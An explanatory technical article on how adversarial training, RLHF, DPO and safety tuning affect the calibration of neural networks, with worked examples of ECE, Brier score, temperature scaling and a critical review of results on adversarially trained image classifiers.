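# How adversarial training and safety tuning change the confidence of language models

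## Confidence, calibration and the training methods compared

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a predictor is and how often it turns out to be right. If rain falls on 80% of the days for which a forecaster announced an 80% chance of it, the forecaster is calibrated at that level. The same test applies to a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly assigning probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one): of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote the condition for perfect calibration as

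$$P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p)=p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence attached to the answer.

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further before release. They use example conversations, human judgements about which of two responses is better, and sometimes attacks designed to make the model fail. These methods can all shift the model's probabilities, even though they aren't designed to improve calibration. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tends to concentrate a language model's probability on fewer answers. Adversarial training, which is training on inputs or internal activations perturbed to make a model fail, tends to make image classifiers less confident. It is much less clear whether adversarial training has the same effect on transformers,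 the neural-network design behind today's language models.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, make the practical case with two models that are each right 90% of the time. If one model's confidence drops on the wrong tenth, a user knows which answers to check. If the other's does not, its errors look just like everything else it writes. Often no human reads the output at all, and an automated agent uses confidence to decide whether to act, ask or stop. Yet when the two authors went through the public reports on nine recent models, among them GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, they found dozens of benchmark scores and no calibration figures. (They offer this as an illustration rather than a full survey. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include such figures.)

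### Four readings of confidence on one question

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) illustrates one of its prompts with the question "Who was the third president of the United States?" There are at least four ways to find out how confident a model is that the answer is Thomas Jefferson.

**Token-level confidence** is the probability the model assigns to the token or tokens of the answer. Suppose the prompt lists Monroe, Jefferson, Adams and Washington as options A to D and asks for a single letter. The model spreads its probability over its whole vocabulary: say 0.06 on A, 0.60 on B, 0.12 on C, 0.02 on D, and the other 0.20 on tokens such as "The". Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, remove the stray part by dividing by the total for the four letters:

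$$\hat{p}_j(x)=\frac{\pi_\theta(j\mid x)}{\sum_{k\in\{A,B,C,D\}}\pi_\theta(k\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(j\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to letter $j$ after prompt $x$. Jefferson's share is 0.60/0.80, or 75%. Kadavath and colleagues point out that without the letters, an answer's probability splits among its possible wordings, so "Jefferson" competes with "Thomas Jefferson". For a free-text answer, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, often correcting for length because each extra token lowers the product.

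**Sampled-answer confidence** is the share of repeated samples that agree in meaning. The illustrative prompt lists five sampled answers: James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington. Two of the five are Jefferson, so the confidence in that answer is 40%. The method works without access to the model's internal probabilities, but it requires a rule for deciding when two answers mean the same thing.

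**P(True)** is the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. The prompt contains the question, a proposed answer such as "Thomas Jefferson", and the options (A) True and (B) False. The probability the model gives to (A) is its confidence. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) was typically near 50% and poorly calibrated without worked examples in the prompt, and that adding examples improved its calibration. Showing the model several of its own sampled answers also helped it judge any one of them, though more for short answers than for long ones such as computer code.

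**Verbalised confidence** is the confidence a model states in its output, as a number ("I am 90% sure") or a phrase. Phrases must be converted to numbers before they can be scored. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) mapped seven phrases onto an evenly spaced scale, with "very low" at 0, "medium" at 0.5, "high" at 0.83 and "very high" at 1.

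These readings can differ for the same model on the same question, and good calibration in one does not guarantee it in another. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) makes a related distinction between calibration at predicting the next token and calibration at answering questions. Ordinary users of a chat model see only the text, so well-calibrated token probabilities don't help them unless the interface or the wording conveys those probabilities.

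### Scoring calibration

Researchers most often summarise calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, compare mean confidence with accuracy in each bin, and average the differences:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, $|B_m|$ their number, $n$ the total, and $\mathrm{acc}$ and $\mathrm{conf}$ the accuracy and mean confidence within the bin. Ten invented predictions, in bins 0.2 wide, show the arithmetic (a tick marks a right answer):

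| Bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.95 ✓, 0.95 ✓, 0.90 ✗, 0.85 ✓, 0.85 ✗ | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.75 ✓, 0.70 ✗, 0.65 ✓ | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.01 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.55 ✓, 0.45 ✓ | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.15 + 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.26. Halving the width of the bins raises it to 0.33 for the same ten predictions. Putting them all in one bin lowers it to 0.06, because the model's overconfidence at high confidence levels is then offset by its underconfidence at low ones. Ten predictions are far too few for a real estimate, but ECE depends on binning in large samples too, and papers bin predictions differently. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width; Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins holding equal numbers of predictions and counted only the top answer to each multiple-choice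 question; Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used ten equal-width bins and counted all four options. ECE values are therefore safer to compare within a paper than across papers.

ECE is also biased upward, because taking absolute values turns sampling noise into apparent error. In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) built simulated prediction tasks where they could compute every outcome's true probability exactly. Even when they scored those true probabilities, a binned measure closely related to ECE was above zero on two of their three tasks.

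The Brier score avoids bins altogether:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{p}_i-y_i)^2$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the confidence in prediction $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. For the ten predictions it is 0.274, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would earn.

The main weakness of ECE is that it can be zero even when a model's confidence does not help the user decide which answers to trust. Seven of the ten answers were right, so a model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.7 would have an ECE of exactly zero. Its Brier score would be 0.21, which is better than 0.274 but well above the zero of a perfect forecast. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. However, it combines calibration with the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones,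 so a change in the score alone is not enough to determine which of the two changed.

### Temperature scaling

The standard repair for a miscalibrated model uses a single number. Before a network outputs probabilities it computes a raw score, or logit, $z_k$ for each option $k$; the softmax function exponentiates these and divides by their sum. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ beforehand:

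$$\hat{p}_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Setting $T$ above 1 moves the probabilities closer to equal, and setting it below 1 moves them closer to certainty. In the quiz example, $T=2$ lowers Jefferson from 75% to 51%, and $T=0.5$ raises him to 95%. He stays first in both cases because dividing the logits by the same positive constant preserves their order, as does the softmax. The top answer, and hence the accuracy, therefore doesn't change. Mattei and Loureiro proved that temperature scaling is the only method with this property among those that transform the logits linearly. The guarantee covers only the top-ranked answer, and a chat model that samples its words at a higher temperature will sometimes pick a lower-ranked one.

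The chosen $T$ is the value that minimises the log loss (the average of $-\log$ of the probability given to the correct option) on labelled examples that the model did not train on. Guo and colleagues used this method to cut the ECE of a 110-layer image network from 16.5% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

A single temperature cannot correct both overconfidence and underconfidence, however. In the ten-prediction example, a $T$ above 1 would lower the top five confidences, which are too high, but also the bottom two, which are already too low. This limitation makes temperature useful as a diagnostic. If a single $T$ removes most of the calibration error that a training method introduced, the method mainly scaled up the logits by a similar factor across questions. Otherwise, the error varies from question to question.

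### Less confident when wrong, yet worse calibrated

"Overconfidence" has at least two meanings in this literature, and they can point in opposite directions. The overconfidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy over all answers; it is positive for an overconfident model and negative for an underconfident one. Confidence on errors is the mean confidence on wrong answers only. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, a study of image classifiers, define "over-confidence" as confidence on errors. Two invented models show why the choice matters:

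| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence on errors | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 98% | 80% | +3 points |
| Model B | 85% | 70% | 45% | −15 points |

B is badly underconfident overall. It is right 85% of the time, but its confidence is only 70%, a gap of 15 points compared with 3 for A. B looks far better than A when they are judged by their confidence on wrong answers, which is 45% for B and 80% for A.

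B is worse calibrated than A, as measured by ECE, however their confidences are spread over the bins. The gap between average confidence and accuracy equals the error rate times the average confidence on errors, minus the accuracy times the average shortfall from full confidence on right answers. That is 4 points minus 1 for A, and 6.75 minus 21.75 for B. Grabinski and colleagues cite an inequality under which the ECE is at least the size of this gap, so it is at least 3 points for A and 15 for B. Adding the two parts instead of subtracting them gives an upper limit, because the difference between confidence and accuracy within any bin is at most the average distance between each confidence and its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). This limit is 28.5 points for B and 5 for A, so A's highest possible ECE is below B's lowest.

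A user might still find B's confidence informative, because confidence can be too low overall and still drop noticeably on wrong answers. The usual measure of this property, called discrimination, is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The ten predictions above contain seven right answers and three wrong ones, which makes 21 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in eight pairs and ties in one. Counting the tie as half, the AUROC is 8.5/21, or about 0.40, which is worse than chance. Subtracting ten points from every confidence would change the calibration but not the AUROC.

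The averages for A and B do not determine the AUROC, which depends on the full ranking of answers by confidence. They do imply a mean confidence on right answers of about 99% for A and 74% for B, so the difference in mean confidence between right and wrong answers is 19 points for A and 29 for B. B could well be worse calibrated than A, yet have confidence scores that better separate right answers from wrong ones. A temperature below 1 could close B's calibration gap, but it would also raise B's confidence on wrong answers.

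### What the training methods optimise

Adversarial training replaces the ordinary loss on each example with the worst loss that a small disturbance can cause:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Bigl(\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Bigr)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $x$ is an input with correct label $y$ from the training data $\mathcal{D}$, $\delta$ is a disturbance no larger than $\epsilon$, $L$ is the loss, usually the log loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) solves the inner maximisation with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input in a direction that raises the loss and pulls it back if the disturbance exceeds $\epsilon$. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent then adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss at the disturbed inputs. Words can't be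 changed by arbitrarily small amounts, so language versions swap or add words, or disturb the numerical activations inside the network.

Under this formula, training might lower confidence because less confident predictions reduce the loss where attacks succeed. If an attack can push the probability of the correct label down to 1%, the log loss is 4.6, compared with 0.7 for a model that gives that label 50%. But the objective doesn't tie the drop in confidence to the model's accuracy on undisturbed inputs, so training may correct overconfidence or overshoot into underconfidence like model B's.

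Preference-based tuning usually follows a fixed order. It starts from a base model, one trained only to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues that training on example prompts $x$ and responses $y$, minimising

$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta)=-\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the response's token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. This is the log loss again, another proper scoring rule, so its ideal solution has token probabilities that match frequencies in the data. Those are frequencies among the example responses, which need not match how often the model itself is right.

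Next comes the reward model, a network with parameters $\phi$ that gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ a score $r_\phi(x,y)$. It learns from pairs in which people preferred one response, $y_w$, to another, $y_l$:

$$L_{\mathrm{RM}}(\phi)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\,\log\sigma\bigl(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\bigr)$$

The logistic function $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns the difference in scores into a probability that people prefer $y_w$. In the RLHF step proper, the language model generates responses and its parameters change so as to maximise

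$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\bigl(r_\phi(x,y)\bigr)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\bigr).$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is the average, over responses from the new model, of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$; it is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The positive number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. For a fixed reward function $r$, the ideal solution has an exact form, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives as

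$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Bigl(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Bigr),$$

with $Z(x)$ the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose the reference model gives Jefferson 60% and Adams 40%, and the reward for Jefferson is higher by 1. The ideal tuned model then gives Jefferson 92% with $\beta=0.5$ and more than 99.99% with $\beta=0.1$. If the reward model had favoured Adams by the same margin, the ideal tuned model would give Adams 83% with $\beta=0.5$. The calculation doesn't use the model's accuracy on questions about presidents. Confidence after RLHF depends on the starting probabilities, the reward and $\beta$, so it matches accuracy only if the reward happens to produce that match.

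Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, reaches for the same solution without training a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for $\pi^*$ expresses the reward through the policy (the language model considered as a chooser of responses):

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Substitute this into the reward model's loss and the $Z(x)$ terms cancel, since both responses answer the same prompt. With the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, what remains is the DPO loss:

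$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\,\log\sigma\Bigl(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Bigr)$$

Training then looks much like supervised learning on a fixed dataset of comparisons, according to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025). The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. This is a log loss for predicting which response people prefer. The truth of a response affects the loss only through people's choices.

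Safety tuning is any fine-tuning meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. A developer can use SFT on example refusals, DPO on pairs in which the refusal is preferred, RLHF with a reward model that scores harmlessness, or adversarial training on prompts that try to defeat the refusals. These methods affect a model's probabilities differently, so a claim that safety tuning harms or helps calibration means little unless we know which methods the developer used.

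## Adversarially trained image classifiers

By 2017 image classifiers had become much more accurate, but also more overconfident. Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer network of a 1990s design with a modern 110-layer one on CIFAR-100. The small network's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while the deep network's confidence was far above its accuracy. Calibration tended to be worse in deeper and wider networks, and in those trained with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, or with weaker weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They also found that late in training the log loss on held-out images could rise while the error rate kept falling. By then the network's predicted classes were mostly fixed, and further training raised the probabilities assigned to them, including the wrong ones.

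If ordinary training inflates confidence once the examples have become easy, then adversarial training might hold it down by keeping them hard.

### Seventy-one robust models

To see how such training affects confidence, Grabinski and colleagues took 71 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers that resist attacks. The networks came from its ℓ∞ category, in which an attacker may change each pixel value by at most a small amount ε. For each architecture, they also obtained a conventionally trained network, training it themselves for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and using an existing one for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

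They ran the networks on clean images and on images altered by two attacks, projected gradient descent (PGD) and Squares. Many of the robust networks had been trained against PGD or a similar attack. Squares uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients, and tries random changes within a fixed limit until the predicted label flips. None of the networks had been trained on Squares, so it gives some idea of how they behave on unfamiliar disturbances.

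On clean CIFAR-10 images, the conventionally trained networks were highly confident whether they were right or wrong. The robust networks were generally less confident in both cases. They were less confident in their errors on clean images and under both attacks, PGD and Squares. PGD affected the conventional networks more drastically, making them more confident on average in wrong answers than in right ones. Under Squares, the robust networks' average confidence hardly changed, while that of the conventional networks fluctuated a lot. Results on CIFAR-100 were similar, although the robust networks had only a slight advantage on clean images.

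The robust networks were less accurate on clean images. A conventional WideResNet-28-10, a common architecture on the leaderboard, classified 95.1% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 87–90% for several robust versions. The gap on clean images was larger on ImageNet, where the conventional network scored 76% on clean images, 0% under PGD and 11% under Squares. Five robust networks scored 53–68%, 29–45% and 42–61% respectively. The robust networks were again less confident in their errors, but five networks from three research groups are too few to generalise from, as the paper acknowledges.

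Lower confidence is more useful if it falls mainly on the wrong answers. The AUROC figures for six CIFAR-10 networks show how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones:

| Architecture and training | Clean | PGD | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, conventional | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial, modified pooling | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
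| WideResNet-28-10, conventional | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| WideResNet-28-10, adversarial | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| WideResNet-28-10, adversarial, learnable activations | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

An AUROC of 0.09 under PGD means that a user who trusted the more confident answers would nearly always trust the wrong ones. Adversarial training fixes this, but it lowered the AUROC on clean images by about five points in both architectures. Averaged over all the CIFAR networks, the robust and conventional groups separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well on clean images. On clean ImageNet photographs, the conventional network did best.

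One of the two modified networks recovered most of the loss, and the other recovered some of it. The pooling change filters out high frequencies where the network shrinks its internal image. The activation change replaces the usual ReLU function, which passes positive values and blocks negative ones, with a function that the network learns. The evidence on activations is limited because only one network on the leaderboard used anything other than ReLU. Still, it suggests that adversarial training is only one of several influences on a network's confidence.

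Two architectures were much less confident than the rest on clean CIFAR-10 images, with or without adversarial training. One normalises its features and final weights to a fixed length, and the other combines three networks. Both were underconfident when they were right but still comparatively confident when they were wrong.

The comparison between the groups also doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. Some of the robust networks were trained on extra data, while none of their counterparts were. The leaderboard entries come from dozens of papers with their own losses and training schedules, whereas the CIFAR counterparts were all trained the same way. Part of the difference in confidence may therefore come from these differences in data and training methods.

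Grabinski and colleagues described the robust models as less confident and better calibrated in an earlier workshop version of their study. But in the full paper, they found that the models were consistently less confident than conventional models on errors, but not always better calibrated, especially on clean images.

### Calibration errors that are too large

That caveat is hard to reconcile with the calibration errors in the same paper. For CIFAR-10 it reports these averages, with the standard deviation between models:

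| Models | Clean | PGD | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.67 ± 0.12 | 0.68 ± 0.11 | 0.66 ± 0.12 |
| Robust | 0.19 ± 0.15 | 0.27 ± 0.17 | 0.21 ± 0.14 |

The reported clean ECE of 0.67 can't be an ordinary ECE for these networks, so the apparent reduction of more than two thirds from adversarial training can't be taken at face value. Most of the conventional networks classify about 95% of clean images correctly. If such a network's confidence is at or above its accuracy in every bin, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy, which can't exceed about 0.05 because confidence can't exceed 100%.

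A very underconfident network could have a larger ECE, but to reach 0.67 with 95% accuracy, it would need a mean confidence of about 34% or less on its right answers. The same paper shows that the conventional networks are highly confident in their right answers.

One possible explanation lies in the definition. Grabinski and colleagues define a whole family of calibration errors with an exponent $p$:

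$$\mathrm{ECE}_p=\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\text{confidence}-\text{accuracy at that confidence}\bigr|^p\Bigr)^{1/p}$$

The ordinary ECE has $p=1$. A larger $p$ gives more weight to the largest gaps, and as $p$ goes to infinity, $\mathrm{ECE}_p$ approaches the single largest gap. For an overconfident network with 95% accuracy, the average gap is at most 0.05 and no gap exceeds 1, so $\mathrm{ECE}_p$ is at most $0.05^{1/p}$. This bound is 0.22 for $p=2$ and doesn't reach 0.67 until $p$ is about 7.5. With a large enough $p$, $\mathrm{ECE}_p$ could reach 0.67 if one bin with few examples had a large gap, but the paper doesn't give $p$ or the binning with these figures.

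It is unclear what the table measures. It may be average confidence on errors, which would explain why the conventional models' figures barely change between clean images and PGD attacks, even though their accuracy collapses. This reading fits the robust models less well. In a ten-class task the top class always gets at least 10% of the probability, so an average of only 19%, with such a wide spread between models, would be strange.

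This affects which models appear better calibrated, as well as by how much. If 0.19 were an ordinary ECE for the robust models, they would be much worse calibrated on clean images than overconfident counterparts with 95% accuracy, whose ECE can be at most 0.05. The CIFAR-100 figures are also doubtful, because the caption describes the robust models as significantly better on all images, yet under PGD they average 0.23 and the conventional models 0.22. The paper warns that ECE is hard to interpret when accuracy is below 50%, as it is for CIFAR-100 under PGD. The evidence on how confident the models are when they are wrong doesn't depend on these figures, but the claim of better calibration needs support from elsewhere.

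### Clean and corrupted images

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) report calibration errors of a plausible size in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*. They trained a ResNet-18 in several ways and tested it on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-10-C, which has the same images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and compression. They computed ordinary ECE with 15 bins.

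Their disturbances were much smaller than usual. Researchers normally train on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, where 255 is the full range of a pixel value; the ℓ∞ network below used ε = 1/255, which gave the best accuracy on corrupted images. The ℓ2 network limits the overall size of the disturbance instead of the change to each pixel value. The "layerwise" one also disturbs activations inside the network. All figures are percentages:

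| Training | Clean accuracy | Clean ECE | Corrupted accuracy | Corrupted ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 95.1 | 2.9 | 74.6 | 16.6 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 93.3 | 3.9 | 82.7 | 10.8 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 93.6 | 3.7 | 83.4 | 10.5 |
| Adversarial, layerwise | 93.1 | 4.0 | 84.1 | 9.9 |

Adversarial training made calibration slightly worse on clean images and much better on corrupted ones. It is tempting to credit the improvement to lower confidence, but the numbers point the other way. When a network is overconfident throughout, adding its ECE to its accuracy gives its mean confidence. On clean images these sums fall from 98.0% for conventional training to between 97.1% and 97.3% for the adversarial versions. On corrupted images they rise, from 91.2% to between 93.5% and 94.0%. (If some bins are underconfident, the sums are upper limits. Kireev and colleagues did find that every CIFAR-10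 network needed a temperature above 1, mostly from 1.2 to 1.5, so overconfidence was the general pattern.)

At this small radius, adversarial training lowered confidence on clean images by less than one point and accuracy by 1.5 to 2 points, which made the networks more overconfident. On corrupted images, confidence probably rose a little, but accuracy rose by 8 to 10 points, which improved calibration by closing much of the gap between the two.

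The difference remains after temperature scaling. With temperatures fitted on clean images, the ECE on corrupted images fell to 11.3% for the conventional network and to between 5.1% and 6.5% for the adversarially trained ones. A uniform change in the size of the logits therefore can't explain the whole advantage, which is consistent with much of it coming from better accuracy.

At larger radii, ECE does seem to fall mainly because confidence falls. The ECE on corrupted images kept falling as ε grew, but at ε = 8/255 accuracy on those images was 73.8%, no better than with conventional training, so higher accuracy doesn't explain the lower ECE. Kireev and colleagues point out that a classifier that gives every class the same probability is perfectly calibrated. A low ECE after heavy adversarial training could therefore mean only that the network spreads its probability more evenly across classes.

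The benefit does not carry over reliably to larger images either. On corrupted photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, ℓ∞ training raised the ECE from 10.0% to 12.4%, while ℓ2 training lowered it to 9.4%. After temperature scaling, the ℓ2 network no longer had an advantage: its ECE was 6.5%, compared with 6.4% for conventional training.

### How an attack limits confidence

The role of the radius is easiest to see in a linear classifier with two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. The classifier computes a score $w\cdot x+b$ from the input $x$, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns the score into the probability of class $+1$. The margin $m=y(w\cdot x+b)$ is positive when the classifier is right. The log loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, so a larger margin always means a smaller loss.

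Now let an attacker change each input value by at most ε. The worst choice is to move every value $x_i$ by ε in the direction that lowers the margin. Doing so costs $\varepsilon|w_i|$ for each value, and the costs add up:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y\bigl(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\bigr)=m-\varepsilon\|w\|_1,\qquad \|w\|_1=\sum_i|w_i|$$

Next separate the scale of the weights from their direction. Write $s=\|w\|_1$ for the scale and $d=m/s$ for the margin per unit of scale. For a correctly classified input, $d$ is the smallest ε at which an attacker can reach the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. The adversarial training loss on $n$ examples becomes

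$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\bigl(1+e^{-s(d_i-\varepsilon)}\bigr).$$

Ordinary training is the case ε = 0. If some boundary puts every training example on its correct side, all the $d_i$ are positive and every term in the loss shrinks as $s$ grows. Training can then always lower the loss a little by enlarging the weights without moving the boundary, and this pushes the confidence $\sigma(sd_i)$ towards 1 on every training example.

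With an attacker present, any example closer to the boundary than ε has $d_i-\varepsilon<0$, and its loss grows without limit as $s$ increases, roughly like $s(\varepsilon-d_i)$. If every boundary leaves at least one such example, increasing $s$ eventually adds more loss on these examples than it removes on the others, so the best $s$ is finite. Confidence therefore stays below 1 on clean examples too.

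A small invented case shows what happens to calibration. The input is a single number and the boundary is at zero. In each class, 70% of the examples lie at distance 3 from the boundary and 30% at distance 1, all on the correct side. Let ε = 2. The attack brings the distant examples to distance 1 on the correct side and pushes the near ones to distance 1 on the wrong side. The loss is

$$L(s)=0.7\log(1+e^{-s})+0.3\log(1+e^{s}),$$

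which is lowest where $\sigma(s)=0.7$, at $s\approx0.85$. On attacked examples this classifier is 70% confident and right 70% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated there. On clean examples its confidence is 93% at distance 3 and 70% at distance 1, or 86% on average, while it gets every one of them right. Training has calibrated the classifier for a world in which someone attacks every input. In a world without attacks, it is underconfident.

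Real test images include some errors, so suppose that 5% of fresh examples carry the opposite label, wherever they lie. The conventionally trained classifier, with confidence near 100%, is overconfident by 5 points. The adversarially trained one has a mean confidence of 86% and an accuracy of 95%, so it is underconfident by 9 points. Adversarial training has lowered confidence on errors from about 100% to 86%, but it has also nearly doubled the ECE.

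The result depends on the radius. With ε below 1 in this example, the attacker can't push any input across the boundary, so the loss again has no finite minimum and confidence climbs towards 1. This is consistent with the small-radius networks of Kireev and colleagues, which were still overconfident. It would also explain why adversarial training can worsen clean calibration either by lowering accuracy more than confidence, as in those networks, or by lowering confidence too far.

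Direct evidence for underconfidence on clean images is weaker than the argument for it. In the study of 71 networks, the clearest cases are the two unusual architectures, which were also underconfident without adversarial training. However, Kireev and colleagues cite the RobustBench paper for the finding that adversarial training can degrade calibration on clean images. Unlike a linear classifier, a deep network can also curve its decision boundary to fit attacked training images. If it fits them all, training again pushes the logits to keep growing. In practice, weight decay and a limited number of training steps keep the logits finite with or without adversarial training.

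### Inputs near the boundary

In the example, adversarial training lowered confidence most for inputs near the boundary. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) found in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* that conventional networks are generally most overconfident on such inputs. For each test image, they searched for the smallest disturbance that would change the network's prediction, then ranked the images by the size of that disturbance and split them into ten equal groups.

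On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, accuracy and confidence were both higher in the groups of images that were harder to attack. Confidence exceeded accuracy in every group, and the gap was generally widest among the easily attacked images. The ECE was close to zero for the images that were hardest to attack. On ImageNet, however, the most easily attacked group was relatively well calibrated, which Qin and colleagues tentatively attributed to the larger training set and less overfitting.

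None of the networks in this part of the study had adversarial training, so the correlation doesn't show that it would help. The correlation does suggest that adversarial training lowers confidence on roughly the right inputs, though not necessarily by the right amount.

Qin and colleagues developed a different method, which sets the amount by comparing confidence with accuracy. They trained on clean images with softened labels: instead of asking the network for 100% on the correct class, they asked for less and spread the remainder over all the classes. Each of the ten groups got its own target $t$ for the correct class. After every pass through the training data they adjusted it by the overconfidence gap of the matching group of validation images:

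$$t_{\text{new}}=t_{\text{old}}-\alpha\,(\text{mean confidence}-\text{accuracy})$$

The positive number $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. An overconfident group gets a softer target, and an underconfident one a harder target, up to 100%. They compared this with temperature scaling and with confidence-calibrated adversarial training, a method that trains on attacked images while reducing the confidence in their labels. The clean ECEs, in percent, were:

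| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional training | 2.49 | 6.11 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.80 | 4.26 |
| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | 2.37 | 7.95 |
| Softened labels by ease of attack | 0.64 | 2.27 |

The adversarial method barely changed the ECE on CIFAR-10 and raised it on CIFAR-100, even though it reduces confidence on attacked images by design. Knowing which inputs are easy to attack improved calibration, but training on the attacks did not, at least on clean images. The softened labels also helped on corrupted images, cutting the ECE on CIFAR-10-C from 16.7% to 6.4% with a smaller network, without training on any adversarial examples.

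### From convolutional networks to transformers

These experiments used convolutional networks, which apply the same filters to small patches across an image. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and treats them much as a language model treats tokens. The two designs can differ in calibration even before adversarial training. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared recent image classifiers and found that the newest, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated. Their calibration worsened less with model size and on shifted data than that of older models. Neither model size nor the amount of pretraining fully explained the difference, so the researchers concluded that architecture was a major influence.

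The mechanism in the linear example could nevertheless operate in both designs, because both usually end in a linear layer. Park, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Impact of Regularization on Calibration and Robustness*, write the logit for class $c$ as

$$z_c=\|w_c\|\,\|f\|\cos\theta_c+b_c,$$

where $f$ is the vector of features that the rest of the network passes to the final layer, $w_c$ the weights for class $c$ and $\theta_c$ the angle between them. The offsets $b_c$ end up close to zero. Lengthening $f$ therefore multiplies all the logits by about the same factor and leaves the top class unchanged, just as a lower temperature would. In a deep network the scale $s$ can grow through the features as well as through the final weights.

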